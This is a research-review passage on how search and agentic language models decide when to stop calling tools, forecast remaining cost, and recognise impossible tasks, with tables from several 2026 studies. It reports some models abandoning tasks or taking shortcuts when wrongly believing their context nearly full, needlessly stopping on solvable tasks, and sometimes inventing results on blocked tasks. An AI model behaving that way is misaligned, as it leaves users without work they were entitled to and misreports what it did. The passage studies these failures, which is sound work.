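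Every model whose judgments were recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. When a search first returned one of the two paragraphs with the necessary facts, most of the models tested on this called it useful 77 to 98 percent of the time, so they weren't just calling everything useless. Qwen2.5-7B called it useful only 57 percent of the time.

The judgments had little effect on what the agents did. The table covers questions on which the tool never worked and the agent judged five results in a row useless. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the judgments come from a separate run on the same questions.

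| Agent | Questions with five useless judgments in a row | Questions it then answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 (0.4%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 (0.3%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 (7%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 (0.4%) |
| Search-R1 | 165 | 29 (18%) |

The seventh agent, Claude Sonnet 5, did better, running out of actions on 45 percent of such questions. Qwen2.5-7B has fewer questions in the table because it often stopped too early instead. When the tool was broken, it answered about half of the questions, typically at its second action, after a single useless result.

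Answering would often have been worthwhile. When the harness forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of the 284 questions. The three smallest models were right 15 to 17 percent of the time when they answered at that point, and at most 7 percent when they continued. Wrong and missing answers are treated the same in these figures. A user who prefers no answer to a guess that is wrong five times out of six might not want a small model to answer from memory, but the extra searches would be wasted either way.

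The models' estimates of their chances of success don't explain why they kept searching. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chance if it continued, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chance if it answered immediately, and Llama-3.1-8B underestimated that chance. Even when their own estimates favored answering, Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of 595 decisions and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443.

Asking for judgments separately doesn't explain this either. The open models' reasoning during the run usually included a judgment of the last result, which matched the separate one 87 to 96 percent of the time. Even after a model's own reasoning described five results in a row as useless, the model almost never answered.

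Without extra instructions, the time-matched contrast is negative for all four open models, ranging from −2 to −11 points. In the fitted model, each further useless result lowers the three small models' chance of answering by only 1 to 2 percentage points. Of the three, only Qwen2.5-7B is clearly more likely to answer if it found something earlier, so reasonable answering explains part of its negative contrast.

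An agent can also get a contrast of zero if it answers only after seven useless results in a row, as a simulation shows, because the measure stops at six. But when Zhang and colleagues allowed 16 actions, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 16 of the 300 questions with a broken tool and Qwen3-8B only 13, so a few more failures weren't enough to make these models answer most questions.

In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a competing explanation, arguing that an agent judges search results less objectively when it wrote the query itself. They showed models irrelevant results, presented either as the outcome of the model's own search or as information from outside. Most models correctly rejected the results at a rate roughly 15 to 30 percent higher when they came from outside. But the models rejected results by searching again instead of opening a page, so the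 lower rate for their own searches could reflect either distorted judgment or a failure to act on sound judgment. The separate judgments in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* were accurate even though the model could see that it had made the searches itself. That paper's failed results were easier to recognize, though, because most came from unrelated questions.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, found a similar gap in the decision to use a tool at all. Most mismatches between whether a model needed a tool and whether it called one arose when the model failed to act on its own judgment of whether it needed the tool.

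### A countdown moves the answer to the deadline

The agents might have kept searching because they didn't know that their actions were limited. In another condition, the agent was told in the prompt that it could take at most eight actions, that a missing answer would count as wrong, and that it could answer from its own knowledge. After every result, the harness displayed how many actions remained, and it enforced the limit.

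The three small models now answered more of the questions with a broken tool, but they gave 51 to 79 percent of those answers on the last allowed action. The researchers then raised the limit to 16 actions and changed the prompt and the counter to match. The table shows the results when the tool never worked. The second column gives the median action among the questions the agent answered.

| Agent with a countdown | Action at which it answers: limit of 8 → 16 | Tool calls per question | Right answers |
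|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 → 16 | 6.8 → 13.4 | 9.0% → 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 → 16 | 7.0 → 14.4 | 5.7% → 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 → 16 | 5.8 → 12.0 | 20.3% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 → 7 | 4.6 → 6.7 | 33.0% → 34.7% |

The small models made about twice as many calls, but their success rose by only about one point, averaged over the three failure patterns that the researchers ran with both limits. That rise is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Their time-matched contrast with the eight-action countdown was between −10 and −20 points. The countdown made them answer, but the deadline determined when they gave most of those answers.

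The countdown still raised the three small models' overall success by between 2 and 14 points. Qwen2.5-7B gained the most because it stopped giving up so early. Its success rose from 16.0 to 40.7 percent when the tool failed once and then recovered. The Budget Tracker, which also raised accuracy by showing agents their remaining budget, may have helped partly by keeping them working.

Waiting for the deadline was also sensible here because unused calls had no value, as in the tests of BATS. An agent that knows its deadline loses no accuracy by using every call if it answers in time.

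### A price, a rule and a visible count

To test whether a penalty would make agents stop sooner, Zhang and colleagues kept the countdown and told the agent that it would earn 1 point for a right answer and lose 0.05 points for each search or lookup. An agent with a 15 percent chance of being right from memory can expect to earn 0.15 points by answering, so two useless searches take away two thirds of that.

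The small models kept searching even when waiting had a stated penalty. When the tool never worked, they still gave 53 to 86 percent of their answers at the last action. After the penalty for calls was subtracted, their scores were about the same as with the countdown alone.

The table compares this with the other changes to the prompt. Each cell shows overall success in percent and then the time-matched contrast in points.

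| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 19.2, −11 | 26.3, −2 | 44.8, −6 | 50.9, −7 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 21.3, −16 | 26.9, −19 | 42.3, −32 | 51.7, +1 |
| Countdown | 32.8, −18 | 31.2, −10 | 46.4, −20 | 58.1, 0 |
| Countdown and price per call | 32.6, −18 | 31.7, −17 | 45.8, −19 | 57.5, +9 |
| Stopping rule in words | 20.6, −31 | 26.7, +9 | 43.9, −18 | 52.6, +8 |
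| Visible count of useless results | 36.0, −24 | 26.6, −14 | 42.6, −15 | Not tested |

Allowing Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer from memory barely changed their success. The same permission made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but at the wrong times. When the tool was going to recover after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55 percent of questions before seeing any real result.

The stopping rule was to answer from the agent's own knowledge after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it to some extent, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B stopped early regardless of how they had judged the results. With the visible count, the harness added the agent's latest judgment and the number of useless results in a row to the conversation, along with an instruction to weigh continuing against answering. The contrast stayed negative in all three models tested, so losing count wasn't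 the main problem. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded most often with this prompt because it answered sooner, whatever the results were.

A reasoning mode also made agents answer sooner without making them more responsive to the evidence. With the basic prompt, switching reasoning on raised the share of questions Qwen3-32B answered with a broken tool from 11 to 97 percent. But when the tool was going to recover after two failures, the model answered 47 percent of the questions before seeing a real result. Its contrast was +1 point (uncertainty range −18 to +17). Its average success over the four patterns tested still rose from 46.4 to 54.0 percent, so answering too soon reduced its success less than searching to the end.

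The researchers also gave agents a second search tool that always worked, so an agent could stop using the broken one without giving up on the question. The prompt described the second tool as slower and more expensive, and suggested using it when the first didn't help. By the fourth action, Qwen3-32B had switched tools on 95 percent of questions, Qwen3-8B on 73 percent, Qwen2.5-7B on 49 percent and Llama-3.1-8B on 17 percent. Llama-3.1-8B found only 5 percent of the answers, compared with about 50 percent when the first tool worked.

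### Letting the harness apply the rule

Since the agents judged results accurately but didn't act on their judgments, Zhang and colleagues made the harness act on them. After every result, the harness copies the conversation and, in the copy, asks the agent to judge the result. If the agent judges it useless, a counter goes up by one. Any other reply resets the counter. When the counter reaches five, the harness tells the agent that it can no longer search and must answer. Until then, the agent can stop at any time.

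| Agent | Success over all patterns: unaided → with rule | Success when the tool never works |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% → 23.7% | 4.3% → 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% → 32.8% | 0.0% → 14.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% → 47.4% | 0.7% → 15.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% → 57.2% | 2.7% → 26.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1% → 59.8% | 0.0% → 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (100 questions) | 63.2% → 65.3% | 40.0% → 51.0% |

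The contrast inevitably rose, because the harness now did the stopping. It reached between +33 and +40 points in the five agents for which the researchers could calculate it. A more informative result is that doubling the limit didn't change the median action at which the agents answered. The rule also rarely did harm when the tool worked or recovered within three failures. The researchers could rule out a loss of more than 5 points for every open model except Qwen3-8B, for which they couldn't do so in two of these four patterns.

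Two controls tested how much the judgments contributed. In the first, the harness used random judgments that labeled results useless about as often as the model did. For the three small models, the real judgments beat the random ones by 1 to 3 points, while the total gain over the unaided agent was 3 to 6 points, so some of the gain came from making the agent answer at all. In the second, a simple program labeled a result useless if it contained few words from the question. This did about as well as the agent's own judgment. The failed results were usually completely off topic, which made them easy to detect this way.

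The rule has no clear advantage over a countdown when judged by success alone. The countdown did 9 points better for Qwen2.5-7B and about equally well for the other three open models. Combining the two worked at least about as well as using either one alone. The countdown discouraged agents from answering too early, and the rule stopped them from waiting for the deadline.

An advantage appears when calls have a price, but it is modest. The rule makes three to five extra calls to the model per question for the judgments. If each of these cost as much as a search, the rule would do worse than the countdown. The researchers avoided most of that cost with a keyword program that read the judgment from the agent's own reasoning. At 0.05 points per call, the countdown with this version of the rule beat the countdown alone by 0.045 points per question for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.022 for Qwen3-8B. There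 was no difference for Qwen3-32B. (The version isn't suitable for Qwen2.5-7B, which seldom wrote down a judgment.)

Stopping after five useless results also doesn't suit every setting. Zhang and colleagues chose that threshold on separate questions whose tools recovered after at most three failures. When the tool recovered after five, the rule forced an answer just before the first useful result could arrive, and Qwen3-8B's success rate dropped from 41.0 to 19.7 percent. When each call carried a 0.05-point penalty, the best simple policies in hindsight stopped sooner. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best was to answer after three results, useful or not.

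The enforced rule makes stopping depend on evidence, but it isn't fully calibrated. Someone still has to estimate how often tools recover and decide what a call is worth. The rule also doesn't account for how likely the agent is to answer correctly without the tool, so it treats a question the agent could answer from memory the same as one it could only guess at.

### Larger models

Most of these experiments used small open models, and the larger ones behaved differently in some ways. With a countdown, Qwen3-32B usually answered around its sixth action instead of its eighth. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that it wouldn't stop more often as failed results accumulated, but by their original measure its stopping rose by 32 points. When the comparison was matched for time, however, the difference was zero, with a range from −6 to +5. The model answered just as often when it had found something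 useful earlier, so its stopping depended mostly on time. Doubling the limit moved its answer by only one action, although it made 46 percent more calls on questions with a broken tool.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without any added instruction or rule. It answered 69 of 100 questions with a broken tool. The researchers hadn't saved most of its judgments, so they used a version of the contrast comparing tools that failed from the start with tools that failed from the third result on. Sonnet 5 scored +12 points (range +5 to +18), and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −2. Sonnet 5's score is considerable, since even the enforced rule gave the open models only +8 to +19 points on this version. This result rests on 100 questions and an unplanned analysis, and the researchers didn't test Sonnet 5 with a countdown.

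With a stated price, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 66.3 percent of the time on 200 questions, compared with 51.8 percent unaided and 61.1 percent with the enforced rule. The comparison slightly favors the price because the researchers had fixed some formatting problems before testing it. When the tool was broken, the model answered nearly every question, usually at its seventh action, but a longer run of failures did not make it more likely to answer. A developer who uses this model and cares only about success may not need the rule.

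Training an agent to search didn't reliably teach it when to stop. When its search tool was broken, Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search through reinforcement learning, used all its allowed actions on 45 percent of the questions. It answered another 27 percent from memory after one or two searches.

### Less obvious failures

Zhang and colleagues repeated the central tests on 300 new questions, with the time-matched contrast as the main measure from the start, and the main findings held. The findings also held on FEVER, a set of factual claims that the agent must label as supported or refuted. The enforced rule raised success on FEVER by 13 to 20 points, partly because a guess is right half the time.

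The harness created all of these artificial failures, but a real search tool is more likely to return something on topic but unhelpful. A harder test used paragraphs on related subjects, or the right articles with the sentences that held the answer removed. The open models called these results useless 76 to 97 percent of the time. After judging five results in a row useless, they answered 2 to 23 percent of the questions, which is more than before.

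Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested how agents respond when a search tool reports failure. They removed the passages containing the answer from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The tool then returned either the best remaining matches, as search engines normally do, or a message that it had found no reliable results. The agents could make up to eight calls. These are the results on 300 HotpotQA questions.

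| Agent | Declined to answer: normal results → failure message | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.3% → 97.3% | 1.4 → 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.3% → 100% | 1.1 → 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% → 80.3% | 6.4 → 6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3% → 4.0% | 4.1 → 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0% → 4.7% | 3.3 → 3.1 |
| Search-R1 | 0.0% → 0.7% | 3.5 → 5.2 |

The message prevented many wrong answers from the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5, but none of the agents made substantially fewer tool calls. Haiku searched just as much as before and then declined to answer. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory, and across the two question sets combined they were right about 39 percent of the time without any help from the tool.

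Qwen3-8B made only 1.4 calls per question with normal results, but 7.9 in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* when the tool never worked. The newer test used different prompts, and its passages looked relevant. About two thirds of the agents' wrong answers copied words from those passages. The appearance of the failed results and the way the harness presents the task therefore strongly affect whether an agent searches for too long or accepts a wrong answer too soon. In *DeepStress* (2026), another test with degraded documents, agents built on GPT models generally searched more as quality fell, especially at high reasoning effort, while most specialized open models hardly changed how much they searched.

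Agents can also keep searching after they have the evidence they need. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Ganguly (2026) inserted a passage that settled the question into the agent's conversation. In 19 of 51 runs, an agent using the open model Nemotron still searched until its budget ran out and gave no answer. A rule that counts useless results might not have helped, because the agent already had the evidence.

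## Agents' forecasts of what a task still needs

An agent can pace itself only if it can tell roughly how much work remains and whether that work still fits its budget. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can forecast this. Most of them predicted they would finish sooner than they did, and they recognized many failures only near the end of the run.

### Asking for a forecast at every turn

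The researchers recorded an agent's whole run on a task. They then gave the same model the record of the first turn, the number of tokens used so far and the token limit. The model had to estimate a range for how many more tokens the task would take, or answer "impossible" if it thought the task could no longer succeed within the limit. They repeated this with the record of the first two turns, the first three, and so on up to the turn before last. Because the model made its forecasts after the run, the forecasts couldn't change the run or add to the tokens it used.

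Five models attempted four kinds of task:

- Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get a box permanently stuck. The limit was 2,500 tokens.
- The search questions came from HotpotQA, with a limit of 3,500 tokens.
- The software issues came from SWE-bench, and a run could last up to 160 turns.
- Warehouse simulates an electronics distributor, with limits on time, storage and spending instead of tokens. It has no natural definition of success, so the researchers added a cash target and limits to each finished run, chosen so that half of the runs met them.

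For runs that succeeded, each forecast received a score:

score = (1 if the range contains the true remaining cost, otherwise 0) × (1 − width of the range / true remaining cost)

The first factor is coverage. The second is tightness, which can't fall below zero. If an agent actually needs another 1,000 tokens, these invented forecasts would score as follows.

| Forecast | Coverage | Tightness | Score |
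|---|---|---|---|
| 800 to 1,100 tokens | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 500 to 1,300 tokens | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 700 to 950 tokens | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "Impossible" | – | – | 0 |

This score favors narrow ranges so strongly that even an ideal forecaster would often miss. If a task is equally likely to need anywhere from 500 to 1,500 more tokens, the best answer is a range from about 960 to 1,500, which contains the true number only 54 percent of the time. The models were told to make their ranges as tight as possible while still covering the true number, but the prompt didn't specify how often the ranges had to be right. Low coverage alone therefore doesn't show that a model misjudged its own uncertainty.

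### Optimistic forecasts and late alarms

Each cell below shows the percentage of tasks the model completed, followed by the percentage of its forecasts on successful runs that contained the true cost. Warehouse has only the second number.

| Model | Software issues | Search questions | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9 / 30.3 | 75.8 / 23.1 | 56.2 / 46.4 | 35.9 |
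| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8 / 22.3 | 71.1 / 36.5 | 51.6 / 45.1 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8 / 23.2 | 53.9 / 20.7 | 39.1 / 8.8 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8 / 44.3 | 68.0 / 21.4 | 35.2 / 36.0 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3 / 6.5 | 35.2 / 0.0 | 7.0 / 10.8 | 17.3 |

In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Weaker models made more optimistic forecasts than stronger ones.

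An agent's success at a task had little to do with how well it forecast what the task still needed. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, but they give this figure for different pairs of measures in different places. The correlation between success and coverage, calculated from the table, is 0.44 across the 15 combinations that have both numbers. This correlation comes entirely from Qwen3-235B, which did badly on both measures, and is about zero among the other four models.

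On runs that eventually failed, the models still answered that the task was feasible more than 70 percent of the time after 60 percent of the budget had been used. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Some of these answers were reasonable at the time, because "feasible" is the right forecast when most runs succeed and nothing has visibly gone wrong, even if the run later fails. That reasoning doesn't justify Qwen3-235B's forecasts on Sokoban, where it failed 119 of 128 puzzles. In 86 of those failures, it never answered "impossible".

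Forecasts changed as the run went on but didn't reliably improve. Counting forecasts from every turn instead of only the first raised Gemini's feasibility score on Sokoban by 21.9 points and lowered Qwen's on software issues by 12.5 points. In Warehouse, the researchers compared the models with a simple calculation that assumes the remaining turns will use as much storage and money per turn as the past ones did. The models usually predicted storage better than the calculation did, but often did no better on spending.

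GPT-5.2 made all these forecasts with reasoning switched off, and the other models used a low reasoning setting. Each reply could have at most 800 tokens. The results may therefore understate how well the same models could forecast if they reasoned for longer.

### Why the cost is hard to predict

The number of tokens an agent still needs also depends on chance. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) note in *TokenCast* that token use can differ by more than a factor of ten when the same agent repeats the same task. When token use varies this much, no forecaster could give a range that is both narrow and reliable.

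Costs also compound, because the harness sends the whole conversation to the model at every call. If a step adds g tokens to the conversation and n calls follow, it adds n × g tokens to their combined input. An agent that opens a 10,000-token file with 20 calls to go will add 200,000 tokens to its later input. (This can't explain the optimism on software issues in *BAGEN*, where the count left out repeated text.)

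Ouyang and colleagues asked agents for ranges that should contain the true cost 90 percent of the time, which makes it possible to check their confidence. They compared the agents' forecasts with those of a small statistical model trained on records of other tasks. The model uses features such as the length of the last input and the number of calls without progress.

| Forecast | Agent: coverage, average width | Outside predictor: coverage, average width |
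|---|---|---|
| Total cost, before the run | 52.7%, 354,000 tokens | 82.0%, 753,000 tokens |
| Remaining cost, after each call | 77.0%, 232,000 tokens | 91.2%, 379,000 tokens |

The agents' ranges were much too narrow, especially at the start. But before the run, their best single guesses were nearly as accurate as the outside predictor's. For GPT-5.4 on software issues, the average error was 144,000 tokens for the predictor and 152,000 for the agent. During the run, the errors fell to 80,000 and 126,000, so the predictor made better use of what had happened so far.

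The researchers also used the predictor to decide when to cut off recorded runs. This approach used 21.3 percent fewer tokens on average than a fixed budget that let the same share of runs finish. That share includes runs that ended in failure, so the test doesn't show how many successful runs were allowed to finish.

### Training a forecaster

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to make these forecasts on small Sokoban puzzles. They trained it first on 794 examples with correct answers, then with reinforcement learning, using a reward similar to the score above. After the examples alone, its accuracy at telling feasible cases from impossible ones rose from 25.5 to about 90 percent on a test set split evenly between the two.

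The starting figure is surprisingly low, since always answering "feasible" would give 50 percent. The untrained model correctly identified only 5 percent of the impossible cases and 46 percent of the feasible ones. A model that seldom answers "impossible" should do much better than that on feasible cases, so many of its answers were probably in an unusable format. Part of the improvement probably came from learning to answer in the right format.

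Forecasting how much a task still needed was harder. For the examples, the researchers built each range around the true remaining amount, and the width they chose strongly affected the result.

| Training | Coverage | Median error of the range's midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 65.5% |
| Examples within 10% of the true cost | 26.3% | 45.1% |
| Examples within 30% | 37.4% | 53.9% |
| Examples within 30%, then reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 28.2% |
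| Examples within 500 tokens | 84.7% | 67.9% |
| Examples within 1,000 tokens | 89.5% | 169.5% |

The last two rows show that a model can cover far more than 47 percent by giving wide ranges, though the paper presents that figure as the limit that coverage reached. More accurately, training didn't produce ranges that were both narrow and usually right. Reinforcement learning improved the midpoint considerably, but without the examples first, it taught the model to answer "impossible" every time.

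The same training gave coverage of 56.7 percent on search questions and 78.5 percent on spending in Warehouse. On software issues, the trained model got only 28.9 percent of feasibility judgments right and covered none of the true costs. Forecasters kept only 17 to 36 percent of their reward on tasks they hadn't trained on, and the one trained on search questions had no coverage on Sokoban. Developers would probably need to train a separate forecaster for each kind of work.

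### Stopping at the first "impossible"

Even an imprecise forecast can be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that if the harness had ended each run as soon as the model answered "impossible", it would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have ended some runs that went on to succeed, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

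Warehouse accounts for 545 of these 562 false aborts, where the forecast wrongly called a task impossible. On the other tasks, stopping did almost no harm but usually saved less.

| Task | Tokens saved on failed runs, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|
| Search questions | 0% to 19% |
| Sokoban | 11% to 48% |
| Software issues | 7% to 51% |
| Warehouse | 42% to 91% |

The Warehouse results may overstate both the savings and the losses. The researchers made half of the cases impossible by choosing targets or limits that the recorded run didn't meet, and some of those targets were probably impossible to meet from the first turn.

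The reported false-abort rates, from 2.2 to 6.6 percent, are shares of all forecasts, apparently including those from failed runs, so they can understate the share of successes lost. For Qwen3-235B on Sokoban, the paper lists one false abort in 1,038 forecasts, or 0.1 percent, but the model solved only nine puzzles, so that one mistake lost it a ninth of its successes. The reported savings also don't subtract the compute used to get the forecasts.

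Whether to accept such a trade depends on what a success is worth. Suppose that an agent attempts 100 tasks and fails 50 of them, and that each failed run costs $1. A cautious rule saves 28 percent of that money and loses 1.6 successes. An eager rule saves 64 percent and loses 4.2. (These are the two ends of the reported ranges, which may not belong to the same models.) The net gain is

money saved − successes lost × value of a success

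| Value of a success | Cautious rule | Eager rule |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | +$6.00 | +$11.00 |
| $8 | +$1.20 | −$1.60 |
| $20 | −$18.00 | −$52.00 |

The eager rule is best if a fixed bug is worth $5 to the user, the cautious rule is best at $8, and letting every run finish is best at $20. At $20 each, the four fixes lost by stopping early are worth $80, more than the $32 saved.

The calculation changes if the user has a fixed budget and can spend the savings on new attempts. At $1 per attempt, the $32 saved by the eager rule pays for 32 attempts, and about 13 percent of those attempts must succeed to make up for the successes the rule lost. New attempts at tasks the agent has already failed may succeed less often than that.

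### Reading failure from a model's activations

A harness can estimate whether an agent will fail without asking the model. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical model, called a probe, to predict failure from an agent's internal activations at the end of each action. They tested it on two tasks, using three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. In TextCraft, the agent crafts an item by following recipes with several steps, and in WebShop it buys a product that matches a request.

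The activations contained information about failure within the first few actions. After one action by Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, a run that would fail had an 86 percent chance of a higher failure score than one that would succeed. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, this figure was 59 percent after the first action and 90 percent after the third. Visible signals, such as error messages and reply length, were less informative. *BAGEN* tested different models and tasks, so comparing the two studies can't show whether activations reveal failure before a given model would report it.

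The harness checks the probe's score after each of the first six actions and ends the run if the score exceeds a threshold. The user chooses the share of successful runs that must survive all six checks. This share is harder to control than with a single check, because if two checks each spare 98 percent of successful runs, between 96 and 98 percent survive both, depending on how many of the same runs they stop. The researchers therefore searched 46,656 combinations of strictness levels across the checks for the one that saved the most tokens while sparing the required share.

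The figures below are percentages of all tokens the agents generated, so they aren't directly comparable with the savings on failed runs in *BAGEN*.

| Agent and task | Saved when keeping 90% of successes | 95% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, TextCraft | 60.2 | 45.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TextCraft | 34.7 | 17.2 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TextCraft | 47.3 | 26.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, WebShop | 35.9 | 20.6 | 11.3 |
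| Llama-3.2-3B, WebShop | 24.7 | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WebShop | 54.9 | 41.5 | 26.4 |

A user who values success highly would choose one of the columns on the right. Having this choice is an advantage over stopping at the first "impossible", where the model's usual behavior determines the trade-off.

The method can guarantee the chosen share, but only if the user tests the finished rule on new runs. If n successful runs all survive the test, then with 95 percent confidence the true share is at least

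0.05^(1/n)

A guarantee of 95 percent requires 59 successful runs, 98 percent requires 149, and 99 percent requires 299. More runs are needed if the rule stops any of these. The savings in the table come from rules that were not tested this way. On average, those rules kept close to the intended share of successful runs, but some repetitions of the experiment fell short.

Collecting the data also costs money. Ruan and colleagues recorded 800 runs for each combination of agent and task. If a developer has to pay for those runs and the rule saves 45 percent of an average run, recovering the cost takes about 1,800 more runs, even if monitoring is free. The developer also needs the model's activations, which companies that sell access to models online don't normally provide. The researchers worked from recorded runs, so they didn't measure how much time the rule saves in practice or how much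 it helps to spend the saved tokens on new attempts.

### Tasks that cannot be done

Predicting failure involves judging both whether the agent is good enough and whether anyone could complete the task. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, isolated the second question. They ran three strong models on solvable tasks, found the tools that every successful run had used, and removed them. People checked 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and agreed that 94 percent of those were impossible.

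The agents had to decide before starting whether the available tools were sufficient, and to answer "STOP" if they weren't. Across nine models, the rate of wrongly continuing on impossible tasks ranged from 23.5 percent (GPT-5.5) to 73.9 percent (Qwen3.5-9B). On customer-service tasks with long chains of steps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued 99 percent of the time. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6 to 17.5 percent.

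A low rate doesn't necessarily show good judgment, since an agent that always stops would have a rate of zero. The two models that continued least often, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, also had the lowest success on the original, solvable tasks, at 51 and 50 percent, compared with 57 to 60 percent for the others. They may have been less capable on these tasks, but needless stopping could also explain their lower success.

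*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) paired solvable tasks with blocked versions. In one blocked task, the agent had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked command-line tasks, but it also abandoned the task in the required way, for the right reason and without inventing a result, in only 26. Like the agents that called search results useless and kept searching, it often recognized the problem without acting on it.

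The researchers then used an automated search to improve the harness. When they selected only for correct stopping, the rate of correct stops on the tasks used in the search rose from 45 to 94 percent. A harness selected the same way for retail tasks still stopped correctly on only 8 of 32 new blocked tasks, and the number of solvable tasks it solved fell from 19 to 9 of 32. Selecting for both correct stopping and task success gave 10 correct stops and 19 solved tasks. Each retail result comes from one run per task, so the difference between 8 and 10 is not meaningful, but the drop from 19 to 9 is hard to attribute to chance.

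### Weighing the cost when the odds are known

An agent could have a good forecast and still make a poor decision. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested this by giving a model the probabilities it would otherwise have to estimate. In their simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can guess a box immediately or check one first, but each check multiplies the final reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

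Suppose the chances are 60, 30 and 10 percent. Guessing immediately earns 0.60 on average. If γ is 0.8, checking boxes in order of likelihood until the agent knows where the prize is earns 0.74, so checking is better. If γ is 0.5, the best plan that starts with a check earns 0.45, so the agent should guess immediately.

Qwen3-8B followed the paper's optimal policy in 94 percent of cases when it had the probabilities and could reason before acting. Without the probabilities, which the policy depends on, it did so in 23 percent. With the probabilities but without reasoning, it did so in 20 percent. The drop without reasoning makes it more plausible that the low reasoning settings in *BAGEN* worsened the forecasts, though choosing an action is different from forecasting what a task still needs.

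(The policy as the paper summarizes it, to guess whenever the likeliest box has a probability above γ and otherwise to check, isn't always optimal. With chances of 45, 30 and 25 percent and γ at 0.5, it recommends a check, which earns 0.375, when a guess would earn 0.45.)

In realistic tasks, the probabilities have to be estimated. For factual questions, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and corrected its stated confidence using past results. This reduced the average difference between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3. With the corrected figure, the model was better at deciding when to search, but its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

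They found a similar result in a programming task, where the agent had to read a file whose format it didn't know. It could test its assumptions about the format first or run its code and see whether it worked. The reward included a penalty for each option, and the relative size of the two penalties varied. Reinforcement learning with this reward taught the agent to test first every time, even when running the code carried the smaller penalty. When the agent also received estimated probabilities for each format, it adapted to the penalties, and its average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

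## Token countdowns in released models

Users of released models rarely know an agent's chance of success or the value of its next step, so they can't supply the probabilities that helped in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. But they can tell a model how many tokens it has left, and some companies have built such a count into their products. The evidence on how this count affects when models stop comes mostly from developers' descriptions.

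### Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model's context window is all the text it can use at once, including its own output. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that in Devin, the company's programming agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that the window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise. It also wrote more notes and summaries near the limit, and occasionally used more tokens on these than on the problem.

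An instruction at the start of the prompt didn't stop this, so Cognition repeated it at the end. Cognition also switched on a version Anthropic was testing, which had a one-million-token window, but capped its own use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally.

Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* suggests why. With Sonnet 4.5 and a few other models, Anthropic's software adds the window size to every request and reports the remaining tokens after each tool call. After 180,000 tokens, the report would normally show 20,000 remaining. With the larger window switched on, it would presumably show 820,000, although Cognition's cap was just as close. If so, the reported number affected when the model stopped, even though the real limit was the same.

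These are a developer's observations, and Cognition published no measurements of them. It doesn't report how often the model stopped early, or how many more tasks it finished with the larger window. It also doesn't explain how a model that receives exact counts could underestimate what is left. (The puzzle-solving models that Igbinedion and colleagues studied, which also worried about running out of room, received no counts at all.)

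Anthropic had intended the counts to have the opposite effect, and wrote in its release notes for Sonnet 4.5 that a model's awareness of them "helps prevent premature task abandonment". Both accounts could be right, since a count could keep a model working early in a run but lead it to rush near the end.

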